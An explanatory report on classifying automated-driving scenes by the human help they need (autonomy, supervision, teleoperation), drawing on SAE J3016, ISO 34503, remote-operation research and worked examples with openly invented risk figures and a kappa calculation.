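# Autonomy, supervision or teleoperation: classifying driving scenes by the human involvement they need

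## What does it mean to classify a scene instead of a vehicle?

An automated vehicle needs different amounts of human help at different moments of the same trip. Classifying driving scenes by human involvement means sorting those moments by what a person has to do for the vehicle to get through them safely. A scene here is the situation around a vehicle at one moment or over a few seconds, including the road, the weather, other road users, signs, and any people giving directions.

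A driverless taxi on a ten-minute trip starts on an empty residential street, where it needs no human help. A few blocks later, traffic cones block part of its lane, and the software cannot determine whether the lane is closed or a road crew forgot the cones. The car slows, a staff member in an operations centre looks through its cameras and confirms the closure, and the software plans and makes the lane change. Near the destination, a fallen tree covers most of the road. The software finds no acceptable way past, so the same staff member sets a path for the car, partly over the kerb.

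The car and its software were the same on all three streets, but each scene needed a different level of human involvement: autonomy, supervision or teleoperation. These are working definitions, since no standard sets out such a scheme. The better-known SAE Levels, numbered 0 to 5, instead describe what a driving system's makers designed it to do.

### The vocabulary of SAE J3016

Most of the field's terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice usually called SAE J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued the document in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The document sets conventions for terminology and imposes no requirements. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for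 the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the document's scope expanded from technical terms to human roles and, in later versions, to fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

The central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes operational work, such as steering, braking and making the small corrections that keep a car in its lane, and tactical work, such as choosing a speed, signalling or deciding when to overtake. Both involve watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task excludes strategic decisions about where and when to travel, so a passenger who only picks the destination does not perform it.

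An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, including road types, weather, times of day and locations. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

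When an ADS cannot continue because a component has failed or the vehicle is leaving its ODD, the response is called the fallback. It may end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this state can be as short as braking in the lane, or it can take the vehicle off the carriageway or even back to its depot.

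With these terms the six SAE Levels fit into a small table.

| SAE Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
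| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only SAE Levels 3 to 5 involve an ADS. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how they handle the fallback. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself when a hard shoulder is free, but it cannot guarantee this everywhere in its ODD, so its design depends on a person.

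In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS continues to perform the whole driving task. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, a distant person performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

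SAE International has no separate entry for remote monitoring. It defines only "monitor", a general term for the real-time sensing and processing of data, by people or machines, to operate a vehicle or support its operation. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes monitoring in its definition of remote operation, which covers monitoring, assistance and/or driving. ASN, the Senegalese standards association, lists a standard for low-speed SAE Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes that treats the three as separate functions and allows remote driving only under very limited conditions. The meaning of "remote" also varies. BSI uses it to mean beyond line of sight, whereas SAE International's remote driver may be standing next to the car with a key fob or sitting in the back seat.

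The names of the three scene levels don't fit SAE International's vocabulary well. SAE rejects "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. It reserves "supervise" for a driver who oversees an SAE Level 1 or 2 feature, and it avoids "teleoperation" because the literature doesn't define it consistently. A reader who knows J3016 should therefore not take the supervision level for SAE Level 2, or the teleoperation level for remote driving. The fallen tree shows why, as does SAE's other example of remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the vehicle a new path around unannounced roadworks and the vehicle follows it by itself. A scene that needs a human-made path is at the teleoperation level, even though the person who supplies the path is only assisting in SAE terms.

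### Design intent and the need of the moment

The manufacturer assigns an SAE Level according to the roles its designers intend for the system and the person. SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify the level. Because the level depends on intended roles, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead still has the role of driver. A prototype designed for SAE Level 4 remains at that level while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. An SAE Level 5 system remains at Level 5 even if there is one road it cannot handle.

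The level also belongs to a feature, meaning one function of a driving system within one ODD. The same car may offer cruise control at SAE Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, calls it a common misconception that the levels apply to the whole vehicle. Headline writers still apply them to whole vehicles, as in Božović (2026), *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, which gives the level to the cars of Waymo, an operator of driverless taxis. This does little harm in Waymo's case, because SAE International accepts that a vehicle built for driverless operation on every trip has effectively the same classification as its ADS. Giving a single level to the private car with four features would be wrong.

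The SAE Level can therefore change during a trip, but this does not make a scene-based scheme redundant. The level changes when one feature replaces another, and a new obstacle ahead does not by itself change it. A driver using an SAE Level 2 feature has to watch the road whether the street is empty or crowded. In the taxi, one feature stays engaged from pick-up to drop-off, so the whole trip is at SAE Level 4, even while a person is helping.

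This holds as long as the design relies on assistance rather than remote driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, illustrated the difference to SAE International's magazine editors in 2021 with the example of a vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car. The vehicle must cross a double yellow line into the opposing lane to get past, so it signals the operations centre. Wendling said the vehicle is at SAE Level 3 if a person there steers it past with a joystick, and at SAE Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself. The street, the obstacle and the need for human help are the same in both cases.

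Wendling's verdict is about what the design depends on, and a single episode of remote driving need not change the level. SAE International describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. The vehicle is still classified as Level 4 because the ADS had already performed the fallback. The line between remote advice and remote driving is less settled. A proposal for United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, still describes remote support as a developing area.

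A scene-based scheme classifies each moment of driving by the human involvement it needs, regardless of the vehicle's design intent. If someone in the operations centre is watching while the taxi crosses the empty street, the scene is still at the autonomy level, because the taxi would have crossed safely unwatched. The need also depends on the vehicle. A second taxi with an up-to-date map of the roadworks might handle the cones alone, which would make the same corner an autonomy scene for that taxi and a supervision scene for the first. A scene level therefore describes a combination of surroundings and vehicle, so a street can be called easy only for a particular vehicle.

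Some criticism of the SAE Levels supports separating the two questions. SAE International writes that a system's role is in principle independent of the conditions in which it performs that role, but that for simplicity its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, think this sacrifices too much clarity. They recommend describing a system's capabilities and ODD separately from human roles and responsibilities. They also object to numbering the levels. SAE International calls its levels nominal, so that SAE Level 4 is not "better" than SAE Level 2, but manufacturers and the public read them as a ranking, and some suppliers advertise "L2+". Their evidence comes from one workshop with seven European experts and a reading of selected media and owners' manuals, so it shows how the confusion arises better than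 how common it is.

The simpler alternatives that Kim and colleagues review also tend to have three categories. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, both distinguish assisted, automated and autonomous driving. In BASt's version, the driver keeps full responsibility in the first mode, must resume driving on request in the second, and has nothing to do in the third. These modes resemble a three-level scene scheme only superficially, because they define the role of the person in the driver's seat, and the mode can stay the same when the car goes from an empty street to a blocked one.

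An SAE Level is stable enough for a specification or regulation to refer to it, but a scene level may last a few seconds, and a person or software has to reassign it each time the surroundings change. A scene level can also be wrong in a way that an SAE Level cannot, because it is in effect a prediction that the vehicle will get through safely with a given amount of help. Unlike SAE Levels, scene levels are explicitly ranked from less human involvement to more, and moving up that ranking during a trip is called escalation.

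### Scene, scenario and operational design domain

SAE International defines the ODD but not "scene" or "scenario". Wendling described J3016 as a kind of constitution and left other SAE groups to define scenarios and situations in their own documents. In this report, a scene is a moment, a scenario is a course of events that runs through several scenes, and the ODD is a standing set of conditions that the makers decide before the trip begins.

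At the roadworks, the taxi approaches the cones, waits for oncoming traffic, detects a worker's raised hand, and drives through when the worker waves it on. This is one scenario, but its scenes may need different levels of human involvement. The approach may need nobody, while the worker's gesture may need a person to confirm what it means. A single label for the whole scenario would either require a person's attention during the easy scenes or leave it out during the hard ones.

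Scenarios are the natural unit for testing because a tester can write one in advance and run it many times. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2024) gives them a central role in demonstrating that a system is safe, and requires the demonstration to include remote intervention wherever safe operation relies on it. Scene levels are meant for the vehicle on the road, which has to act before the outcome of the scenario is known.

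A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) does not determine the level of a scene. In SAE International's roadworks example, the construction site lies within the vehicle's ODD, but the vehicle still cannot proceed without help. In another example, an SAE Level 3 feature requires visible lane markings. When the markings are faded for a short stretch, the feature relies on other cues, such as its map or the car in front, and it asks the person to take over only when the markings disappear for longer. Conditions at the edge of an ODD can change within seconds, and SAE International does not treat each brief lapse as an exit from the ODD.

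### Which edition is in force

The definitions above come from the April 2021 edition of J3016. ISO/SAE PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), differs from that edition only in its number, name and minor editorial details. In September 2026 the British catalogue listed PAS 22736 as "Current, Under Review".

The revision has been slow. iTeh Standards, a standards retailer, lists the 2021 text as "to be revised". According to DIN, the German standards institute, the new project began in August 2023 with the planned number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736. "CD" stands for committee draft, which committee members can still comment on, and "TS" for technical specification, the type of document meant to replace the present one. DIN still listed it as a committee draft in May 2026. No new edition had appeared by September 2026, so engineers and regulators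 still cite the 2021 wording on remote assistance and remote driving.

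## How can the three levels be defined?

No standard defines the three scene levels, and no paper or dataset seems to label driving scenes with these words. Even for remote operation alone, *When Stopping Fails* (2026) finds no clear taxonomy, and *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) is an attempt at common terms. Anyone who wants a scale for scenes has to build it from parts made for other purposes.

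The closest wording comes from robotics, where *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) compares full autonomy, supervised autonomy and teleoperation. In Li's account, a teleoperated robot needs no autonomy because a person controls its movements from a console, and a fully autonomous robot needs no person. Supervised autonomy lies between them and has four levels of its own. At the lowest, a robot adjusts itself to a goal set by a person. At the highest, it works as reliably as a human expert and consults people when it judges that necessary. All of these levels describe what a robot can do, and Li does not apply them to particular situations.

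Other researchers define the levels differently. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely controlled robots in rough terrain, counts supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation. Li would therefore classify remote approval of a robot's plan as supervision, while that paper would classify it as teleoperation. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also proposes three categories, but they are roles for the software: an Advisor that only informs, a Co-Pilot that shares the controls, and a Guardian that takes over in an emergency. Like the scene levels, these roles can change within a trip, but they are not ranked, and the response to danger is more software control instead of more human involvement.

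Some driving datasets have labels that resemble these three levels but measure something other than the human involvement a scene needs. The *Semantic VLM Dataset for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives each of 5,192 images a human-checked severity score from 1 to 10, but a vehicle may well handle a severe scene without human help.

### A working definition

The definition below is this reference's own. The level of a scene is the lowest level at which the estimated risk of passing the scene stays within an accepted limit, given this vehicle, this operator and this network link. As a formula:

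L(s, v, o, n) = min { ℓ ∈ {A, S, T} : R(ℓ, s, v, o, n) ≤ r }

Here s is the scene, v the vehicle with its current software, o the person who would help, and n the network link to that person. A, S and T stand for autonomy, supervision and teleoperation, in order of increasing human involvement. R is the estimated risk of passing through the scene at level ℓ, and r is the limit on that risk. The scene's level is the first one, starting from A, whose risk is no higher than r.

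Risk can be expressed as expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose a vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scraping a parked car, with severity 1, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring someone, with severity 1,000. The scrape contributes 0.0001 and the injury 0.001, so the much rarer event makes up most of the risk. Because R is an estimate made in advance, a safe passage may be luck and does not prove that the label was right.

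Someone also has to choose the limit r, because the formula does not determine it. A stricter limit moves scenes to higher levels even if nothing on the road has changed. Two fleets that each report 98% of their scenes at the autonomy level are comparable only if they use the same limit.

The definition assigns each scene the lowest acceptable level of human involvement, even if a higher level would reduce risk further. Human supervision might make even an empty street slightly safer, but someone would then have to watch every vehicle all the time. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) studies staffing needs for one type of scene, the motorway merge, where a remote person supervises vehicles with imperfect software. It uses real traffic data to estimate how many operators would be needed to cover the merges on county-sized interstate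 networks. It also tests whether the same staff could cover more merges if vehicles cooperated over a data link or if larger regions pooled their work.

Finally, "passing" needs a time limit. Without one, a vehicle could wait behind a parked lorry for hours and still count as safe at the autonomy level. A fleet operator might allow thirty seconds on a busy street and several minutes in a car park.

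### Testing the definition

As with the two taxis at the roadworks, the label depends on the vehicle, even when vehicles share an SAE Level. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, point out that one SAE Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night while another cannot. A software update can change the labels as much as a change of vehicle can. An update that enables a taxi to read temporary signs lowers the level of human involvement needed in many scenes, while one that makes the taxi more hesitant raises it in some. Each label therefore needs to be recorded with the software release, and a collection of labelled scenes goes out of date with every release.

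The label also depends on the person. *Tele-Traversability* proposes to build each operator's assessment of risk into the judgement of which ground a robot can cross. For cars, Koopman (2021), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between ordinary and trained drivers in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*. He would limit ordinary drivers to supervising motorway-style lane keeping and speed control. He thinks they cannot safely supervise a car that turns at junctions, and that such a car is likely to be a test vehicle that needs a trained safety driver. By that reasoning, the same junction with the same software can be a supervision scene for a trained person but not for an untrained one.

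Moving a scene up the scale to remote driving may not make it safer. According to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), the remote driver carries a heavier mental load, has trouble judging speed, acceleration and depth, and cannot hear the street. Better equipment helps with some of these problems. *When Stopping Fails* describes deployments in which the remote driver has a 360-degree camera view, a wheel, pedals and even a headset for outside sounds, but it still lists connection delay as a problem. A vehicle that passes a narrow gap within the risk limit by itself may exceed that limit when a remote driver steers. A labeller therefore has to estimate the risk at each level separately, and software that escalates every uncertain scene is not necessarily the cautious choice.

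In some scenes no level meets the limit. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) warns that when the software cannot handle a situation, a remote operator may resolve all of it, part of it or none of it. The scheme therefore needs a fourth outcome, "stop or do not enter". The vehicle should not enter the scene if it can still turn off or wait somewhere safe, and it should stop if it is already inside. A lost connection can lead to the same outcome because it rules out supervision and teleoperation.

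Stopping has its own risk. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) cites a refined definition of the minimal risk condition as a position with acceptable risk. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how dangerous the position is, how often vehicles have to stop like this, and how long they stay there. For example, a taxi that stops on a railway crossing is not safe. If every option exceeds the acceptable risk, the vehicle can only take the least risky one, and the fleet should record a failure instead of a level.

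### Six scenes, step by step

Labelling starts with the formula's assumptions. In the examples below, the vehicle is an SAE Level 4 taxi with a good network link. A trained person in an operations centre can see through its cameras, respond to its queries, set a path for it or drive it slowly.

The labeller then chooses the lowest level of human involvement that lets the taxi pass. The label is autonomy if the taxi can pass alone, supervision if it only needs a person to watch, confirm or veto, and teleoperation if it needs a person to provide a path or steer. The table uses invented risks and a limit of 1.

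| Scene | Risk alone | Risk with a person watching or confirming | Risk with a human path or steering | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stag runs onto the road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | Autonomy |
| A double-parked lorry | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Supervision |
| A horse stands beside a continuous line | 0.8, but not permitted | 0.7 | 1.5 | Supervision |
| A police officer gives hand signals | 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Supervision |
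| Staff divert traffic through a car park | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | Teleoperation |
| A flooded road | 9 | 7 | 7 | Stop, or do not enter |

In the catalogue of Medojevic and colleagues, the stag jumps a fence beside a straight road with a 15 mph speed limit. At that speed a car covers about 13 metres in two seconds. A person watching remotely who needs two seconds to notice the animal and brake will often be too late, so the taxi has to brake by itself. The scene therefore belongs at the autonomy level, even though it is dangerous. If the taxi could not brake reliably, remote help would not make the scene safe, and the taxi would have to drive more slowly there or avoid the road.

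A lorry is standing in an automated taxi's lane with its hazard lights on. The software can plan a way round, but it cannot determine whether the lorry is unloading or waiting in a queue. Overtaking a queue could leave the taxi stranded in the oncoming lane. A person who sees the driver carrying boxes confirms that the lorry is parked, and the taxi pulls out when it detects a gap. Remote steering would be worse, because the person would have to judge the speed and distance of oncoming cars through a screen.

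The formula gives the wrong level for the scene with the horse. The horse is standing still in the lane, and the taxi can only get round it by crossing a continuous line. The taxi could do this at a risk below the limit, so the formula alone would put the scene at the autonomy level. *Guiding, not Driving* describes a similar case, in which an animal blocks the road and the manoeuvre may need a person because of the traffic rules. The definition must therefore also exclude any level that the law or the fleet's own rules don't permit. If the rules require a person's approval to cross the line, the scene belongs at the supervision level.

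The police officer stands at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, and waves the taxi on. The software detects the gesture but cannot determine its meaning, so the taxi waits, which is safe for the moment but blocks the junction. Warg and colleagues mention a similar case when describing a scheme from Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. There, a human driver may have to resume the trip after a police signal has stopped the vehicle. The taxi needs less help, because the software can drive on once the person confirms that the officer is waving at the taxi. If the officer sent the taxi over the pavement and the software could not plan such a route, the person would have to set the path, and the scene would rise to the teleoperation level. If the software could read the gestures reliably, the taxi would need no human help.

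The car park example also comes from the Medojevic catalogue. When congestion builds up at the National Exhibition Centre (NEC) in Birmingham, staff send vehicles through the car parks to make room for a longer queue. The taxi has no map of the car parks, so it has no plan for a person to confirm, which rules out supervision. Instead, a person sets a series of points for the taxi to follow, while the taxi still has to keep its distance and brake for pedestrians. DriveU.auto's vendor page, *Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation Taxonomy*, also leaves responsibility for safety with the automated vehicle in all but one of its modes.

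On the flooded road, water covers the full width. The cameras do not show how deep it is, so a remote operator has no more information about the depth than the software has, and any path the operator draws leads through the same water. The taxi should turn round before it gets there. A person may then send it a detour, but the flood is still not a teleoperation scene, because choosing a route is a strategic decision outside the dynamic driving task and the taxi has not passed the scene.

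### Measuring agreement between labellers

Few labellers will have risk measurements to work from, and two careful people will sometimes give the same scene different levels. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of scenes with matching labels, but it is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of driving interactions, a takeover occurs in 5.9% of the cases. Two people who each marked 5.9% of the cases as takeovers at random would agree on about 89% of them.

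Weighted kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It also treats a mismatch between autonomy and teleoperation as worse than one between neighbouring levels. The formula is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented table, two people labelled the same 100 scenes.

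| | Labeller 2: autonomy | Labeller 2: supervision | Labeller 2: teleoperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1: autonomy | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Labeller 1: supervision | 6 | 16 | 3 | 25 |
| Labeller 1: teleoperation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 56 | 29 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 76 of the 100 scenes. They differ by one level on 22 scenes and by two levels, autonomy versus teleoperation, on the other 2. At one point per level of difference, the mismatches total 26 points, or an average of 0.26 per scene.

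The disagreement expected by chance can be calculated from the totals. Labeller 1 chose autonomy for 60% of the scenes and labeller 2 chose teleoperation for 15%, so 9% of the scenes (0.60 × 0.15) would fall in that cell by chance. Repeating this calculation for every cell and applying the same points gives an expected disagreement of 0.743 per scene. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.26 ÷ 0.743, or 0.65.

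The choice of points affects the result. Without weights, the same table gives a kappa of 0.58. If the wider mismatches count as 4 points, a common alternative, it gives 0.73. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without its weights. The fourth outcome, "stop, or do not enter", has no natural place in a ranking by human involvement, so the simplest solution is to report agreement on it separately.

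Kappa can be low simply because the labellers imagine different vehicles. If one pictures a cautious shuttle and the other a taxi with the latest software, they will disagree even if they read the street in the same way. Both therefore need the same description of the vehicle, the operator and the link. Even identical instructions do not guarantee agreement, though. In *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026), several language models rated the risk of the same scenes with people nearby, and the model that also received images rated a larger share of them as high-risk than the text-only models did.

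A high kappa does not show that the labels are right, either. Two people who both overrate the software can agree on every scene.

### Why difficulty is a different scale

The catalogue that supplied the stag and the car park has its own three levels, which are easy to mistake for levels of human involvement. Medojevic and colleagues, from Coventry University and the company dRISK, interviewed 13 safety experts at the NEC, where a project is introducing an SAE Level 4 shuttle bus. The experts were bus drivers, marshals, event managers and traffic safety staff with three to nine years of relevant experience. The researchers chose them because such people often prevent incidents that would otherwise appear in crash data. In two sessions of about an hour each, the experts described troublesome situations and stuck notes about them on a map of the planned route.

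The researchers sorted the resulting 105 scenarios by whether they challenge the vehicle's perception, manoeuvring or decisions, and then counted the challenges.

| Complexity level | Challenges for the vehicle | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 18 |
| 2 | Two | 59 |
| 3 | All three | 28 |

The article's text gives 14 scenarios for the lowest level, but its table gives 18, which is the number needed to reach the total of 105. The most common combination was perception and manoeuvring, with 42 scenarios, which typically involved an object in the vehicle's way.

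This scale grades how hard a scenario is for the vehicle, but harder scenarios don't necessarily need more human involvement. A roll of carpet on the road challenges both perception and manoeuvring, which puts it at complexity level 2, but a capable vehicle may steer round it alone. When a member of the royal family lands at Birmingham Airport, the authorities suspend all transport services. That seems to challenge only the vehicle's decisions, which would make it complexity level 1, but the shuttle couldn't continue even with remote help. A forklift coming the wrong way down the road is at complexity level 3, and it may leave a person helping remotely no time to act.

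*InterScenes* also suggests that many complex scenes don't need human help. It rates 67.9% of its cases as highly complex, but only 5.9% involve a takeover. Even if all the takeovers happened in highly complex cases, more than nine in ten of those cases had none. The comparison is rough because a takeover shows what a person did, which may differ from what the scene required. Complexity is still useful for estimating R, since a complex scene is more likely to need help.

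The Coventry catalogue is a better source of scenes than of reliable labels. The first author analysed the recordings, and the researchers mention collaborative cross-checking but report no agreement figure. They also acknowledge that single sessions may have missed seasonal situations and that an event venue may not resemble other places.

### Older scales of human and machine control

Older scales grade how people and machines divide work, but they apply to systems and tasks rather than driving scenes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and describes ten levels that run from a person who makes every decision to a computer that decides and acts on its own. At the fifth level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it informs the person in time to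 stop it. These are the "confirm" and "veto" of the supervision level. At lower levels the computer at most offers or selects options, and at higher levels it acts first and reports afterwards, if at all.

A single number does not show which part of the work the person does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree. With the double-parked lorry, the person helps only with the analysis, and the taxi does the rest. In the car park, the person selects the action and the taxi carries it out, whereas a remote driver does both. The teleoperation level covers both arrangements, although steering depends far more on a fast connection than setting a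 path does.

Koopman's 2021 guide defines operating modes by the duties of the person in the car. In assistive mode, the person drives. In supervised mode, the vehicle drives, but the person watches the road and is responsible for safety. In automated mode, the person can ignore the road but still looks after things such as seat belts and cargo. In autonomous mode, the vehicle needs no human driver. Road testing, with a trained safety driver, is a separate mode.

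One car can change modes along a route, for example from supervised on main roads to automated on a motorway. Koopman says the driver must always know which mode is active. This would be hard if the mode changed with every scene, so a scene level is a poor way to tell a driver what to do.

Warg and colleagues note that the software company Zenseact distinguishes only supervised from unsupervised functions. A two-way split of scenes would be easier to remember than three levels, but it would put the lorry and the car park in one class, even though the lorry needs only a confirmation and the car park needs a path.

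There is also a case for more than three categories. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six roles that people play around automated vehicles: operator, supervisor, decider, incident responder, standby and maintainer. A supervisor watches continuously and intervenes without a request. A decider does not have to watch, but answers when the vehicle requests a decision, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. An incident responder has to work out what to do next when the vehicle has no plan, which in many cases corresponds to the teleoperation level.

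Combining Koopman's supervisor and decider in one supervision level can hide a danger. If the taxi classifies the lorry with low confidence, it sends a request and a decider can help. If it wrongly classifies the lorry as parked with high confidence, it sends no request, and only someone already watching can stop it. The two kinds of supervision carry different risks in the same scene, so R needs a separate estimate for each. A fleet operator could also use labels such as "supervision, on request" and "supervision, continuous" to decide whether it needs someone on call or someone watching the screen.

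## How do the levels relate to the operational design domain?

A fleet operator could try to use the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) to set a scene's level. Inside the ODD the vehicle would drive alone, near its edge a person would watch, and outside it a person would supply the path or steer. This would save a lot of work, because developers already write down an ODD and nobody would have to estimate each scene's risk.

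In BASt's *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a German expert working group expects teleoperation to extend the range in which a vehicle can drive and to connect ODDs that are not adjacent. For example, a lorry could drive itself on two motorways, and a remote driver could take it through the town between them.

The idea works fairly well with a driver in the seat. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an SAE Level 3 feature, prompts the driver to take over in heavy rain, in heavy fog or at a construction site, according to Shakeri's (2024) summary in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*. That driver sees the road directly, whereas a remote operator needs a radio link, and this need causes most of the trouble with the mapping.

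### What an ODD describes

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how developers should describe an ODD, mainly for systems at SAE Levels 3 and 4. The description has three main categories. Scenery elements are things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

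The standard distinguishes the ODD from two similar terms. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at a given moment. If a developer designs a shuttle for dry roads and a city wants it to run all year, rain belongs to the target domain but not to the ODD, and during a shower it is also part of the current domain. Where the target domain goes beyond the ODD, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

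A scene resembles the current operational domain, so the shortcut is to compare that domain with the ODD. A match does not prove that the vehicle can manage alone. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will "be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the target domain. A scene can therefore meet every listed condition and still contain something unlisted. In SAE International's roadworks example, the site lay within the ODD, but the vehicle still needed help.

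ISO 34503 gives no support for supervision at the edge of the ODD. Under the standard, the automated driving system (ADS) should carry out a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD, whether or not someone is watching. The standard also sets no requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes, so it does not specify how a vehicle should detect that it is near the edge. In thickening fog, a remote observer using the vehicle's cameras may see no better than the software.

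The mapping assumes that outside the ODD, a remote driver can take over wherever the software can't drive, but remote driving has limits too. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), by Ole Hans and Jürgen Adamy, studies a remote driving system in Las Vegas whose ODD covered only streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, and with a stable connection. A driverless taxi designed for wet nights would operate in conditions that such a remote driving system excludes.

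### The construction site and the lost connection

The most detailed criticism of the mapping comes from Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Three of them work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and one at Vay, a company that develops and operates remotely driven cars. Their main example has four steps:

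1. An automated vehicle drives itself up to a construction site.
2. It calls a remote operator because it cannot get through alone.
3. The operator guides or drives it through the site.
4. The operator disconnects at the far end, and the ADS drives on.

The connection then fails during the third step, while the vehicle is among road workers and shifted lanes. If the site is outside the ADS's ODD, nothing on board is designed to stop the vehicle safely there. It may hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, and argue that a vehicle that can enter it would probably not get approval to drive without a safety driver.

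If the site is inside the operational design domain, the automated driving system can act as the backup for teleoperation, but then it is unclear why the vehicle needed help in conditions it was designed for. Brettin and colleagues conclude that teleoperation is either unnecessary, if the site is inside the domain, or has no backup, if it is outside.

Only the second half of this dilemma is a real safety problem. Stopping safely is easier than getting through, so an ADS may be able to stop but not to proceed, like the taxi at the cones. SAE International's definition of remote assistance presupposes that the ADS has encountered a situation it cannot manage. At the supervision level, a lost connection may only delay the vehicle. At the teleoperation level, losing the connection is more serious because the person may have led the vehicle to a place where the software has no plan of its own.

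SAE J3016 does not resolve the case. As Brettin and colleagues read it, the ADS has to perform the fallback after a relevant system failure or when it leaves its ODD. The second condition cannot apply to a vehicle that is already outside its ODD. For a lost connection, J3016 refers to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

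The ADS may not be running at that moment. BASt assumes that a remote driver deactivates the ADS when taking over, which leaves the vehicle with driver assistance at most. A developer could keep the ADS on standby, but its sensors and computers would then use energy throughout the remote drive.

### Why braking in a straight line is not enough

The simplest backup is to brake as soon as the connection fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun et al., 2025) simulated what would happen to the car behind. The simulations started from about 186,000 scenes in drone recordings of a straight city street in Germany, each with one vehicle clearly following another. In each simulation, the front vehicle lost its connection and braked to a standstill, and the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay.

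The front vehicle braked either at 3.41 m/s², which is between normal and emergency braking, or at half that rate. The researchers used two models of the following driver. In one, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the delay. The other, the "intelligent driver model", adjusts the braking to the distance and speed. It usually produced more collisions. The ranges below show the share of starting scenes that ended in a collision under the two models.

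| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

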